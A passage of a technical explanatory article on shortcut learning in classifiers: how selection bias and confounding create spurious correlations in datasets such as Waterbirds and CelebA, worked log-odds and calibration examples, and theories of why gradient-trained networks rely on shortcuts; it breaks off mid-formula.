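About 95% of each kind of bird is on its usual background, and the odds ratio is about 359. The makers set these numbers when they combined birds and backgrounds, rather than by selecting finished photographs. But an editor would get the same counts by starting with 3,498 images of each combination and keeping all the landbirds on land, 5.3% of the landbirds on water, 1.6% of the waterbirds on land and 30.2% of the waterbirds on water.

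There are 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds. If an engineer discards landbirds at random until 1,113 are left, about 1,057 will be on land and 56 on water. The classes are now equal, but 95% of the birds are still on their usual background. Balancing also makes water a more reliable sign of a waterbird. Before balancing, 85.2% of the images with water showed a waterbird, according to *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), and afterwards about 95% do. According to the same paper, MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, has balanced classes from the outset, but the class probabilities still change sharply once the shortcut is known.

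Balancing all four groups removes the association. The smallest group has 56 images, so keeping 56 from each leaves 224 of the original 4,795. Giving the smaller groups more weight in training avoids discarding the other images.

Making all groups the same size makes the label and the shortcut independent, but they can also be independent when group sizes differ. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) describes the Waterbirds test set as balanced across all combinations of bird and background. *Mind the GAP* reports 2,255 landbirds on each background and 642 waterbirds on each. Bird and background are independent in this test set because each class is split evenly between the backgrounds, even though there are more than three times as many landbirds as waterbirds.

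### Correlations that come from chance

A small sample can contain a correlation by chance, without any selection rule. Ye and colleagues list this sampling noise among the selection biases that cause spurious correlations, but sampling noise and selection rules have different effects as a data set grows.

Suppose animal and background are independent and a collector takes photographs at random. The logarithm of the sample odds ratio then varies around 0 with a standard error of roughly

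√(1/n₁₁ + 1/n₁₀ + 1/n₀₁ + 1/n₀₀)

where the four n's are the numbers of photographs in the four groups. With 10 photographs per group, about 95% of such samples have an odds ratio between 0.3 and 3.5. With 1,000 per group, the range narrows to between 0.88 and 1.13. If the collector instead prefers typical scenes as in the first collection, a sample of 40 photographs typically gives an odds ratio between 10 and 640, and a sample of 4,000 gives one between 66 and 100. More data make the estimate more precise in both cases, but under selection it settles on 81 instead of 1.

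Chance matters more when an input has many features. Among 1,000 irrelevant features, around 50 will have correlations with the label that fall outside the 95% range, whatever the sample size. But in a large sample, even those correlations are too weak to predict much.

Adding data helps with a selection effect only if the new data come from a different process. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, studied datasets of real and computer-generated speech used to train fake-voice detectors. In ASVspoof 2019, the length of the silences was a strong clue to whether a recording was real. Adding training data from a later edition, ASVspoof 5, increased the difference between the classes because the new recordings had similar asymmetries in their silences. The clue nearly disappeared in ASVspoof 5's evaluation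 data, where the organisers had trimmed the silences.

### Other sources of the same table

A label and a shortcut can be correlated because of selection, because they share a common cause, or because the label causes the shortcut. Each of these can produce any table of how often each label occurs with each shortcut, so we cannot use such a table to distinguish selection from the other two.

Selection can produce the desired table of animals and backgrounds if we start with four equally common combinations and keep each in proportion to its share of the table. A label that causes the background can produce the same table if we take the desired mix of animals and draw each one's background from P(z | y). A common cause can also produce it if there are four kinds of region, each with one combination of animal and background, and we take photographs from them in the desired proportions.

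A less contrived common cause, the region where a photograph was taken, also gives the same 90%. Suppose half the photographs come from a green region, where 94.7% of the animals are cows and 94.7% of the backgrounds are grass, independently of each other. The other half come from a dry region, where both figures are 5.3%, again independently. Cows on grass then make up (0.947² + 0.053²) / 2 = 45% of all photographs. Since half of all photographs show cows, 90% of the cows are on grass.

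| Source of the link | How cows come to be on grass | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Editors prefer typical scenes | The link is weaker in a complete count, or reversed among rejected photographs |
| Common cause | Green regions have more cows and more grass | The link disappears within each region |
| Label produces the shortcut | Farmers take cows to pasture | Replacing a camel with a cow changes the ground on which the animal stands |

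Several of these sources can operate at once, so evidence for one does not rule out the others. Comparing photographs within regions also provides little evidence if each region is large enough to contain both pastures and deserts.

Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, trained a classifier to guess the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from estimates of nuisance factors such as viewpoint and background. It did up to eight times better than chance. They argue that these factors do not cause the label and that no common effect is involved, so a confounder must cause both. The claim that no common effect is involved is doubtful. Mao and colleagues describe natural images as passively collected. Someone still had to take each photograph, publish it and include it in the data set. If any of those steps depended on both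 the object and the scene, inclusion is a common effect of the two.

The cause of a correlation is less certain when nobody designed it. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is often the label and gender the shortcut. *Mind the GAP* reports that its training set has 22,880 blonde women, 1,387 blond men, 71,629 other women and 66,874 other men. The odds of being blonde are therefore about 15 times higher for women than for men in this set. Women may dye their hair blonde more often, casting directors may favour blonde women, or photographers may take more pictures of blonde women. The four counts are consistent with any mixture of these causes.

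The most direct evidence of selection is a record of the cases left out of the sample. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* compares people who agreed to have their data linked to a health-insurance database with everyone in the data set. The odds ratio between smoking and having had a proctoscopic examination was 0.76 among those who agreed and 0.69 overall, so selection changed it only slightly.

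Without such a record, researchers can divide the sample odds ratio by a selection factor. The formula is exact, but they have to assume the factor's value because the sample lacks the numbers needed to calculate it. *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies* (Bokern, Rentsch and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to 240 hospital patients with chronic lung disease and COVID-19. Of the 107 who used one type of inhaler, 42 died, compared with 50 of the 133 who used another type, an odds ratio of 1.07. Some people who were just as ill never reached hospital, and the researchers knew how many of them had died but not how many had recovered. Under four assumptions about the missing survivors, the corrected odds ratio ranged from 0.81 to 1.28, and every confidence interval included 1.

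A second collection can also help, because a link between animal and background that differs between the two collections is unstable, even if nobody knows why it differs. In the speech example, the generating software determines both whether a recording counts as fake and how much silence it has. Rubio and colleagues found that the strength of this clue varied greatly between programs. But if two collections share the same bias, comparing them doesn't reveal it. Grunenwald and colleagues tested a method that looks for relationships that hold in every training environment. The method cannot detect a shortcut that is equally strong in all of them, and in that case it works no differently from ordinary training.

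The three sources all change the same factor of the joint distribution, P(Z | Y), so they may affect a classifier similarly. Grunenwald and colleagues simulated selection by keeping texts that matched a shortcut more often than texts that did not, at the same rates as in their test with inserted tokens. With ordinary training, accuracy on film genres fell from 79% to 21% under this selection, and from 74% to 62% when the shortcut came from a common cause. The shortcuts also differed in form and strength, so these results do not show that selection is the more harmful source.

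The source of the correlation matters more to people who want to prevent the problem. If a selection rule created the correlation, an editor can change the rule before training begins. A correlation that comes from where farmers keep their animals will be present in any representative sample, and removing it requires collecting or weighting cases so that the training set no longer represents the population.

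### When selection also depends on shape

The derivation so far assumes that the animal's shape does not affect whether a photograph enters the sample, except through the kind of animal. Annotators who discard unclear photographs break this assumption. If the selection probability is π(y, z, c), then within a class

P(c, z | y, S = 1) ∝ P(c | y) · P(z | y) · π(y, z, c)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Shape and background remain independent given the label only if, for each label, π splits into one part for the shape and one for the background.

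Suppose a dataset starts with photographs of 1,000 cows and 1,000 camels, with each animal split evenly between grass and sand. As before, 90% of the cows and 10% of the camels have a cow-like outline, whatever the background. Annotators then reject every photograph in which both outline and background suggest the wrong animal. This removes the 50 cows on sand with a camel-like outline and the 50 camels on grass with a cow-like one. All the remaining cows on sand have a cow-like outline, compared with 90% of those on grass, so outline and background are no longer independent given the label. Results that assume this independence do not apply to the sample.

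Balancing the four groups doesn't correct the sampling bias. It changes the number of cows on sand, but all of them still have a cow-like outline. The share of cows with that outline has also risen from 90% to 94.7%, so the distribution of shape differs between training and use.

A milder rule, under which annotators reject unclear outlines regardless of the background, breaks only one of the two assumptions. Shape and background stay independent within each class, but the sample still makes shape look more reliable than it is. Unclear outlines like the ones the annotators rejected will appear when the classifier is used.

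Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) documented this more difficult kind of selection in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*. By July 2022, they had found 93 papers on detecting COVID-19 from sounds such as coughs, 44 of which reported a score above 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They had recruited their own volunteers between March 2021 and March 2022 and had recordings from 67,842 people in England, 23,514 of whom had tested positive. Some volunteers came from a random survey of the population, and others came through the national testing service, where most people had taken a test because they had symptoms.

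Enrolment therefore depended on infection, symptoms, age and gender. Coppock and colleagues put the correlation between infection and having symptoms at 0.66 under this kind of recruitment and at 0.15 in a general population where 2% are infected. Part of that difference arises because a larger share of the volunteers were infected, which changes the correlation even if symptoms are no more or less common within each group. If 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people have symptoms, the correlation is about 0.15 when 2% are infected and about 0.45 when 35% are, as among the volunteers. The odds ratio is 7.4 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the share of people infected.

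The best classifier scored 0.846 when the researchers split the recordings at random into training and test sets. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random infected person above a random uninfected one, so 0.5 is chance. The researchers then built a test set with equal numbers of infected and uninfected people for every combination of recruitment channel, age band, gender and six symptom variables. This is group balancing with many more than four groups, and it left 907 infected and 907 uninfected people. The score fell to 0.619 on this test set. The researchers suspect that unmeasured differences explain part of the remaining performance above chance, but their tests of this were inconclusive.

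Selection cannot explain the whole drop, because COVID-19 does cause coughs. Matching on symptoms removes this real link between symptoms and infection along with the part that recruitment added, as balancing would in the second collection of cows and camels. A third test set is closer to the conditions in which people would use the classifier, with symptoms in 65% of the infected and 20% of the uninfected. The classifier scored 0.733 on this set, and a questionnaire about symptoms and personal details scored 0.757. The test sets also differed in other respects, so comparing the classifier's scores across them is rough, but it suggests that unrepresentative recruitment accounts for about half of the fall from 0.846 to 0.619.

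A cough may not be a stable feature, even though the infection causes it, because it was also a reason to get tested. Infected people with a cough were therefore more likely to take part than infected people without one. Recruitment could also create a correlation between coughing and age. If older people volunteered whether or not they felt ill, and younger people mostly when they did, coughs would be more common among young infected volunteers than among old ones, even if the virus caused coughs equally often at every age.

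## What the best predictor on a biased sample does

Ordinary training looks for the predictor with the lowest average loss on the sample. Consider all training photographs with the same shape c and background z, and let p be the share of them that show cows. A predictor that gives each of them a probability q of being a cow has a mean logistic loss of

−p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = p. With enough data and a flexible enough model, ordinary training therefore approaches P(Y = 1 | c, z) in the training distribution. This assumes that the model can recover shape and background from the photograph, and that nothing else in it bears on the label.

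### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the odds of a cow against a camel:

P(Y=1 | c, z) / P(Y=0 | c, z) = [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)] · [P(c, z | Y=1) / P(c, z | Y=0)]

In the graph, shape and background are independent given the label, so the last fraction splits in two:

P(c, z | Y=1) / P(c, z | Y=0) = [P(c | Y=1) / P(c | Y=0)] · [P(z | Y=1) / P(z | Y=0)]

The class proportions and the fraction for shape together make up the odds given shape alone. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The log-odds, which are the logarithm of the odds, are then

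log-odds(c, z) = log-odds(c) + λ(z), where λ(z) = log [P(z | Y=1) / P(z | Y=0)]

The term λ(z) is positive for a background more common among cows, negative for one more common among camels, and zero for one equally common among both. It is the only term that changes across the shift family. On the uncorrelated distribution, where label and background are independent, λ(z) is always zero. Makar and colleagues prove that the best predictor there uses shape alone.

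This is the identity behind naive Bayes, a classification method that treats features as independent given the label and adds up their evidence. Matton and colleagues applied it to language models, assuming that the model's probabilities match the training distribution. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* had already given an equivalent formula, which adds the log-odds from each feature alone and subtracts the log-odds of the class proportions so that they aren't counted twice. Suppose 10% of the animals are cows, and outline and background each match the animal 90% of the time. A cow-like outline alone or grass alone then gives a 50% chance of a cow, which is log-odds of 0. When both are present, adding their log-odds would still give 50%, but subtracting the class log-odds of −2.20 gives the correct answer, 90%.

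By the same formula, changing only the background from sand to grass raises the log-odds by λ(grass) − λ(sand), which is the logarithm of the odds ratio between animal and background. When editors' preference for typical scenes created an odds ratio of 81, the change was log 81 = 4.39. The change would be the same if farmers or regions had produced that odds ratio.

### A worked example

Suppose half the training photographs show cows. Across all the photographs, the shape matches the label 80% of the time and the background matches it 90% of the time. The shape then adds log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 to the log-odds of the animal it suggests, and the background adds log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20. *Complexity Matters* (2024) derives the same weight for a model that has access only to the shortcut.

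When the two disagree, the background outweighs the shape by 0.81, so the prediction always matches the background. The table shows the four possible cases and how often each occurs when the background matches the label 90%, 50% or 10% of the time.

| Shape | Background | Probability given to the true label | Loss | Training (90%) | Uncorrelated (50%) | Reversed (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
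| Right | Right | 97.3% | 0.03 | 72% | 40% | 8% |
| Right | Wrong | 30.8% | 1.18 | 8% | 40% | 72% |
| Wrong | Right | 69.2% | 0.37 | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2.7% | 3.61 | 2% | 10% | 18% |

The predictor is correct in the first and third rows, so its accuracy is 90% in training, 50% on the uncorrelated distribution and 10% when the correlation reverses. A predictor that uses only shape is right 80% of the time on all three distributions.

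Weighted by the frequency of each row, the predictor's mean loss is 0.25 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) in training, 0.88 on the uncorrelated distribution and 1.51 after the reversal. A predictor that uses shape alone has a mean loss of 0.50 on all three. Assigning every photograph a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69. The first predictor does worse than that on the uncorrelated distribution because its predictions are confident but right only half the time.

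Shape still affects the predicted probabilities even though it never changes a decision. A predictor that used only the background would also be right 90% of the time in training, but its mean loss would be 0.33. Adding shape lowers the loss to 0.25 by making the predictor more confident when shape and background agree and less confident when they don't.

The combined predictor is less accurate than shape alone when the background matches the label less than 80% of the time, but its loss is higher only when they match less than about 74% of the time.

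Arjovsky and colleagues' results on Coloured MNIST are close to what the formula predicts. The digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time, while its colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. If the training environments are equally large, colour matches 85% of the time overall and its weight is 1.73, compared with 1.10 for shape. A predictor that always follows the colour would score 85% in training and 10% in the test. The network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test.

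Neither figure fits exactly. No rule based on digit and colour can exceed 85% in training, so the network probably memorised some of the randomly flipped labels. In the test, it must sometimes have based its answer on something other than colour. A network given the same digits in greyscale scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test, close to the 75% possible from shape alone.

### When shape and background are dependent given the label

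The derivation uses the independence of shape and background only once, to split P(c, z | Y) into two factors. If they are dependent given the label, this step fails. Bayes' rule still holds, but the evidence from the background now depends on the shape:

λ(z, c) = log [P(z | Y=1, c) / P(z | Y=0, c)]

Adding λ(z) to the log-odds from shape can then give the background too much weight or too little.

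Adding the log-odds from the background and the shape overstates the evidence when the two features carry some of the same information. For a graded feature, the amount to add is easy to calculate. Suppose greenness averages μ in photographs of cows and −μ in photographs of camels, and is normally distributed with variance σ² around each average. A greenness of z then adds 2μz/σ² to the log-odds of a cow. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) derives weights of this form and notes that the best classifier for one environment uses informative features even if they are not stable.

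Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generated data with two normally distributed features, each with a variance of 1, whose correlation within each class was 0.6. The stable feature alone predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. The best predictor's weight on the shortcut here is proportional to μ_Z − 0.6 · μ_C, where μ_Z and μ_C are the average values of the shortcut and the stable feature in the positive class. The weight is zero for a shortcut that alone predicts the label correctly about 78% of the time. Such a shortcut does not improve a predictor that already uses the stable feature.

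A data set in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* has the opposite property. The stable feature predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. The unstable feature records whether the stable feature is right, as if a photographer had marked the pictures whose outlines are misleading. It is correct 95% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. On its own, it contains no information about the label, so λ(z) = 0 for both of its values. But a predictor that follows the stable feature when the record marks it as right, and reverses it otherwise, is correct whenever the record is, which is 87.5% of the time on average.

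In the test environment, the record was correct only 10% of the time, and a network trained in the ordinary way scored 11.6%. Checking each feature's correlation with the label separately would have missed this problem.

By contrast, reversing an arrow does not always break the formula. In Coloured MNIST, shape causes the label, but shape and colour are still independent given the label, so their evidence adds as it does for cows and camels.

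### Accuracy and calibration

Now suppose shape matches the label 95% of the time, while the background still matches it 90% of the time in training. The weight of shape rises to log(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94, which exceeds the background's 2.20. The predictor then follows shape whenever the two disagree, so its accuracy is 95% on all three distributions. *Freeze then Train* (2022) describes a similar threshold in a model with continuous features. In that model, ordinary training reliably learns the stable features only if their relation to the label is less noisy than the shortcut's.

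A test of accuracy would find no shortcut in this example, but the background still affects the probabilities. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the photographs to which it gives a 70% chance of a cow do show cows. The best predictor on the training distribution is calibrated there, but not after the correlation changes:

| Photographs | Stated confidence | Correct in training | Correct when uncorrelated | Correct when reversed |
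|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background agree | 99.4% | 99.4% | 95% | 67.9% |
| Shape and background disagree | 67.9% | 67.9% | 95% | 99.4% |

After the reversal, the predictor is most confident where it makes the most mistakes. Suppose its users have a person check every photograph with a confidence below 90%. That person would check 14% of the photographs in training and 86% after the reversal. The predictor would already have labelled nearly all of that 86% correctly, while almost a third of its labels on the unchecked 14% would be wrong.

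This predictor's mean loss is 0.12 in training, 0.34 on the uncorrelated distribution and 0.57 after the reversal, compared with 0.20 for a predictor that uses shape alone. Its dependence on the background therefore shows up in its loss but not in its accuracy. Calibration can fail in this way under other shifts too. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Ovadia and colleagues in which calibration got worse under shift even where models kept part of their accuracy.

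Comparing calibration across settings can also reveal a shortcut. In the example, a predictor that takes the background into account cannot give photographs with conflicting evidence a single confidence that is correct in all three settings. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) prove in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* that, under certain conditions, a model calibrated in several settings is free of spurious correlations.

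Shape is clearer in some real photographs than in others, so its average reliability does not determine how often the best predictor relies on the background. Suppose the outline identifies the animal perfectly in 60% of photographs and gives no information in the other 40%. A predictor that uses shape alone and guesses on the unclear outlines is still right 80% of the time. But the best predictor now uses the background only for the unclear 40%. Its accuracy is 96% in training, 80% on the uncorrelated distribution and 64% after the reversal, whereas in the first example accuracy fell from 90% to 10%.

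Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six language models on two tasks with a strong shortcut. In the first, the model judges whether a solution to a math problem is correct, and the shortcut is an opinion at the end of the text. In training, 95% of the incorrect solutions came with the opinion that they were incorrect. Of the correct solutions, 47.5% came with the opinion that they were correct, 47.5% with a statement that the writer was unsure, and 5% with the opinion that they were incorrect. In the second task, the model decides whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal. In training, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women.

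The evidence weight depends only on frequencies, so the statement of uncertainty and the opinion that the solution is correct have the same weight in favour of a correct solution, log(0.475 / 0.025) = 2.94.

The table gives averages for the models trained only to predict the label. The ranking score is the same measure as in the COVID-19 study, and 0.5 is chance level. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

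| Shortcut in the test set | Math: ranking score | Math: calibration error | Occupation: ranking score | Occupation: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.964 | 0.016 | 0.992 | 0.030 |
| Independent of the label | 0.583 | 0.454 | 0.793 | 0.268 |
| Reversed | 0.077 | 0.893 | 0.378 | 0.506 |

The models were well calibrated as long as the shortcut worked as it had in training. After the reversal, their accuracy was 6.4% on the math task, close to the 5% that a rule following only the opinion would get, but 38.6% on the occupation task. Job descriptions may often be clear enough to outweigh gender, as the clear outlines outweigh the background. Models trained on data without the shortcut correlation scored 86.3% on the same biographies but only 71.5% on the math solutions, which supports this explanation.

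### When shape is perfect

If every cow has a cow-like outline and no camel does, P(c | Y=0) is zero for that outline. The odds of a cow are infinite, and evidence from the background cannot change them. The best predictor gives the true label a probability of 1, so its loss is already zero and using the background cannot reduce it.

| Shape matches the label | What decides conflicts | Loss with shape alone | Training loss with both | Gain from the background |
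|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Background | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 95% | Shape | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 99% | Shape | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 100% | Shape | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The background matches the label 90% of the time in every row, so the sampling bias doesn't change. But the benefit of using the background falls to zero as shape becomes more reliable.

Arjovsky and colleagues discuss this case in an imaginary conversation between two students. One student argues that if some predictor makes no errors in any environment, it makes sense to aim for zero training error, although finding that predictor may require data from many environments. The student also suggests that human annotators bring many tasks close to this case, because several people label each image to make the label nearly certain given the picture.

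The argument works only if shape and background conflict in some training photographs. If every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, a perfect shape rule and the background rule both have zero training loss, so the sample gives no reason to prefer either. Matton and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every value of the shortcut occurs with both labels.

When the evidence from stable features is imperfect, sampling bias is enough to explain why a classifier uses a shortcut. The shortcut reduces the training loss, and λ(z) gives the weight it should have under the graph. When the stable evidence is perfect and the sample contains conflicts, sampling bias does not explain the shortcut's use, because a classifier can reach the lowest possible loss without it. Yet Makar and colleagues point to image classifiers that rely on the background even when the object alone would be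 enough. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtract the best predictor's reliance on a shortcut from the trained network's, and count only the excess as shortcut bias.

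## Why trained networks use a shortcut they do not need

Trained networks often use the background even when shape identifies every animal and the best predictor would ignore the background. The causal graph describes how the photographs arose, but not how training turns a limited number of them into weights.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) started the analysis of this gap in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. They constructed tasks in which the stable feature predicted the label perfectly and the shortcut was no simpler to learn, and showed that ordinary training could still produce a model that relied on the shortcut. Most earlier explanations had assumed either that the stable feature was imperfect or that the shortcut was simpler.

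### An easy task and its four points

They call a task easy if it meets five conditions:

1. The stable feature predicts the label perfectly.
2. The stable feature has the same distribution in training and in use, so animals do not become harder to recognise.
3. Stable feature and shortcut are independent given the label.
4. The shortcut takes only two values in training, such as grass and sand. With many weak shortcuts, a classifier could add them up into a perfect one.
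5. Stable feature and shortcut reach the classifier as separate inputs, so it does not have to disentangle them.

Their theory covers linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results to get a score. Let the label Y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let the classifier answer "cow" when the score is positive and "camel" when it is negative. The margin of a photograph is its label times its score. The margin is positive when the answer is right, and among right answers it is larger when the score is further from zero.

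The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights, measured by their sum of squares, that give every training photograph a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Soudry and colleagues (2018) showed that if a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss keeps enlarging its weights, and their proportions approach those of the maximum-margin classifier.

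In the simplest easy task, shape C equals the label, and background Z is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Typical photographs, cows on grass and camels on sand, have a margin of w_C + w_Z, where w_C and w_Z are the weights on shape and background. The exceptions, cows on sand and camels on grass, have a margin of w_C − w_Z. The smallest weights that bring both margins to 1 are w_C = 1 and w_Z = 0, because any weight on the background would lower one margin by as much as it raised the other. The classifier therefore gives the background no weight, even if 99.9% of the photographs are typical.

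### Geometric skew

Real outlines vary in clarity, which the four points leave out. Suppose the shape score is positive for every cow and negative for every camel, but its size varies with the clarity of the outline. The least clear outline has a score of size 0.2 among 900 typical photographs and size 1 among 100 exceptions, because a smaller group is less likely to include a very unclear picture.

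A classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of 5 to give the least clear photograph a margin of 1. With a shape weight of 1.67 and a background weight of 0.67, the least clear typical photograph has a margin of 0.2 × 1.67 + 0.67 = 1, and the least clear exception has a margin of 1 × 1.67 − 0.67 = 1. The sum of the squared weights falls from 25 to 3.2, and this is the maximum-margin classifier. It makes no mistakes in training, but it misclassifies a new cow on sand as a camel if the cow's shape score is below 0.4.

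Nagarajan and colleagues found that classifiers of digits and small object photographs needed larger weights to fit more training examples. They suspect this is because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples, but they take the pattern as given.

Let ‖w_all‖ be the size of the smallest weights on the stable features alone that give every training example a margin of 1, and ‖w_min‖ the size needed for the exceptions alone. (The size, or norm, is the square root of the sum of squares.) The gap between the two is the geometric skew. For a shortcut coded as +1 and −1, the weight on it in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies, leaving out some small constants,

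1 − 2√(‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖) ≤ w_Z ≤ ‖w_all‖ / ‖w_min‖ − 1

If the ratio ‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖ is 0.04, the lower bound is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Changing the background of a typical photograph then lowers its margin by at least 1.2, enough to turn a margin of 1 into −0.2. As the ratio approaches 1, the upper bound approaches zero, and so does the weight on the shortcut. In the paper, the bounds are meant to show the direction of the effect, not its exact size. In the example above, where the ratio is 0.2, the bounds are about 0.1 and 4, and the true weight is 0.67.

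The researchers also created a shortcut by selection in a data set about obesity, where the task was to tell lower from higher levels using 20 features, including height and weight. In the original data, use of public transport was almost unrelated to the label. A maximum-margin classifier gave transport a weight equal to 0.8% of the total norm and made no errors on the test set. The researchers then drew a biased training sample, with 581 people whose transport matched the label and 10 whose transport did not. Training on this sample raised the classifier's weight on transport to 12% of the norm. Accuracy was 99.5% on test cases where transport matched the label and 57.2% where it did not, although height, weight and the other features were as informative as before.

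One of their experiments produced a similar failure without any correlation between the label and the visible shortcut. They tinted photographs of cats and dogs, making 99.9% of the training pictures bluish and about 20 pictures greenish, regardless of the animal. A neural network's accuracy fell by roughly 20 percentage points or more when all the test pictures were greenish. According to the researchers, the difference between the blue and green channels contains a copy of the picture, which turns into its negative when the tint changes. A network that uses this difference does well only on bluish pictures. A causal graph with nodes for animal and tint would show no link between them, so it would not predict this failure.

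### Statistical skew

In the four-point task, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background, but gradient descent approaches that classifier very slowly. At the start, all the weights are zero, so every photograph has the same loss. If a share p of the photographs is typical, the first step raises the background's weight in proportion to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. For p = 0.9 this is 0.8, compared with 1 for shape.

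Later steps have to undo this, but they get smaller as the loss falls. With the loss e^(−margin), which behaves much like the logistic loss, the weights follow an exact formula if the steps are very small:

w_C + w_Z = ln(1 + 2pt) and w_C − w_Z = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

Here t is the number of steps times their size. The table gives the weights for p = 0.9.

| Training time t | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Ratio |
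|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The background's weight levels off at 1.10, and its share falls only because the weight on shape keeps growing, roughly as ln t. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the share falls this slowly, in proportion to 1/ln t, in every easy task without a geometric skew. The decline takes longer when the correlation is stronger. They call this second cause the statistical skew.

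A leftover weight on the shortcut doesn't necessarily cause errors. In the four-point task, exceptions always have a positive margin, so the classifier is still right when the correlation reverses. At t = 10,000, the background would have to be about eight times as strong as in training to change an answer. The statistical skew can cause errors when the shortcut is stronger in deployment than in training, or the stable feature is weaker.

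To isolate this skew in neural networks, the researchers took 30,000 pictures of handwritten digits and used each one twice, once with a shortcut that matched the label and once with the opposite shortcut. They then duplicated the matching pictures until they outnumbered the others 10 to 1. Copies don't change how hard it is to fit the distinct examples, so this adds a statistical skew but no geometric one. The network trained on the duplicated set was less robust to changes in the shortcut than the one trained on the balanced set. The same happened on a ten-class set of object photographs with a coloured line as the shortcut.

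In the object task, however, even the network trained on the balanced set was somewhat sensitive to the shortcut. The researchers suspect this sensitivity has causes specific to neural networks, which their linear theory does not cover.

### Is the loss function to blame?

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attributes this use of shortcuts to gradient descent combined with the logistic (cross-entropy) loss. In the paper's main experiment, each example has 300 numbers. One is the label itself, a perfect stable feature. Another is a shortcut that matches the label 90% of the time before it is multiplied by 10. The other 298 are random noise.

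A linear classifier could solve this task perfectly with a weight on a single number. One trained on 1,000 such examples reached 100% training accuracy, with a loss of about 10⁻⁹, but scored under 40% on a test set where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. It was right on about 90% of the new typical examples and about 30% of the new exceptions.

The classifier fitted the training exceptions by memorising their noise. Adding a small multiple of one exception's noise to the weights raises that exception's margin in proportion to the number of noise inputs, 298, while the margins of other examples change by random amounts in proportion to √298, or about 17. The classifier can therefore fit a few exceptions this way with little effect on the rest. The shortcut's values are so large that a small weight on it is enough to fit the typical examples.

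Puli and colleagues prove that if the exceptions are few, the noise has many dimensions and the shortcut is large enough, the maximum-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the stable feature and classifies at most half of new exceptions correctly. This can happen even when the classifier has fewer weights than there are training examples, so an excess of weights, a common explanation for shortcuts, is not required.

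This result can be read as a geometric skew that arises because a classifier can memorise the noise of a few examples but not of all of them. Fitting the exceptions therefore takes smaller weights than fitting the whole sample. Nagarajan and colleagues derive a positive weight on the shortcut. Puli and colleagues point out that a classifier with such a weight can still have perfect test accuracy, and they add a condition under which relying on the shortcut causes errors.

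They propose giving all training examples the same margin instead. In the experiment above, this requirement gives 1,000 equations for 300 weights, and the only solution puts all the weight on the stable feature. They designed losses that fall as a margin grows and rise again once it passes a threshold, then compared them with the ordinary loss on three benchmarks. The only benchmark not described earlier is CivilComments, where the task is to predict whether an online comment is toxic and the shortcut is the mention of certain demographic groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut where a classifier does worst.

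| Data set | Ordinary loss | Four losses that limit margins |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |

These are averages of two runs each, and the ordinary result on CelebA varied a lot between runs. But all four losses helped on all three data sets without any change to the training data, so the correlation in the data cannot be the whole explanation. The choice of loss cannot fully explain the shortcut either, because the worst group still had error rates of about 17% to 32%. The proof that equal margins remove the shortcut also requires fewer weights than examples, which is not true of these networks.

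### Easier features first

Another explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple features before complex ones. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained a network on Waterbirds and recorded its scores for landbirds on land, for the birds alone, and for the backgrounds alone. The background scores converged much faster than the bird scores.

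They prove that in an approximation of neural networks, the shortcut dominates early training if

βˢ · (2α − 1) > βᶜ

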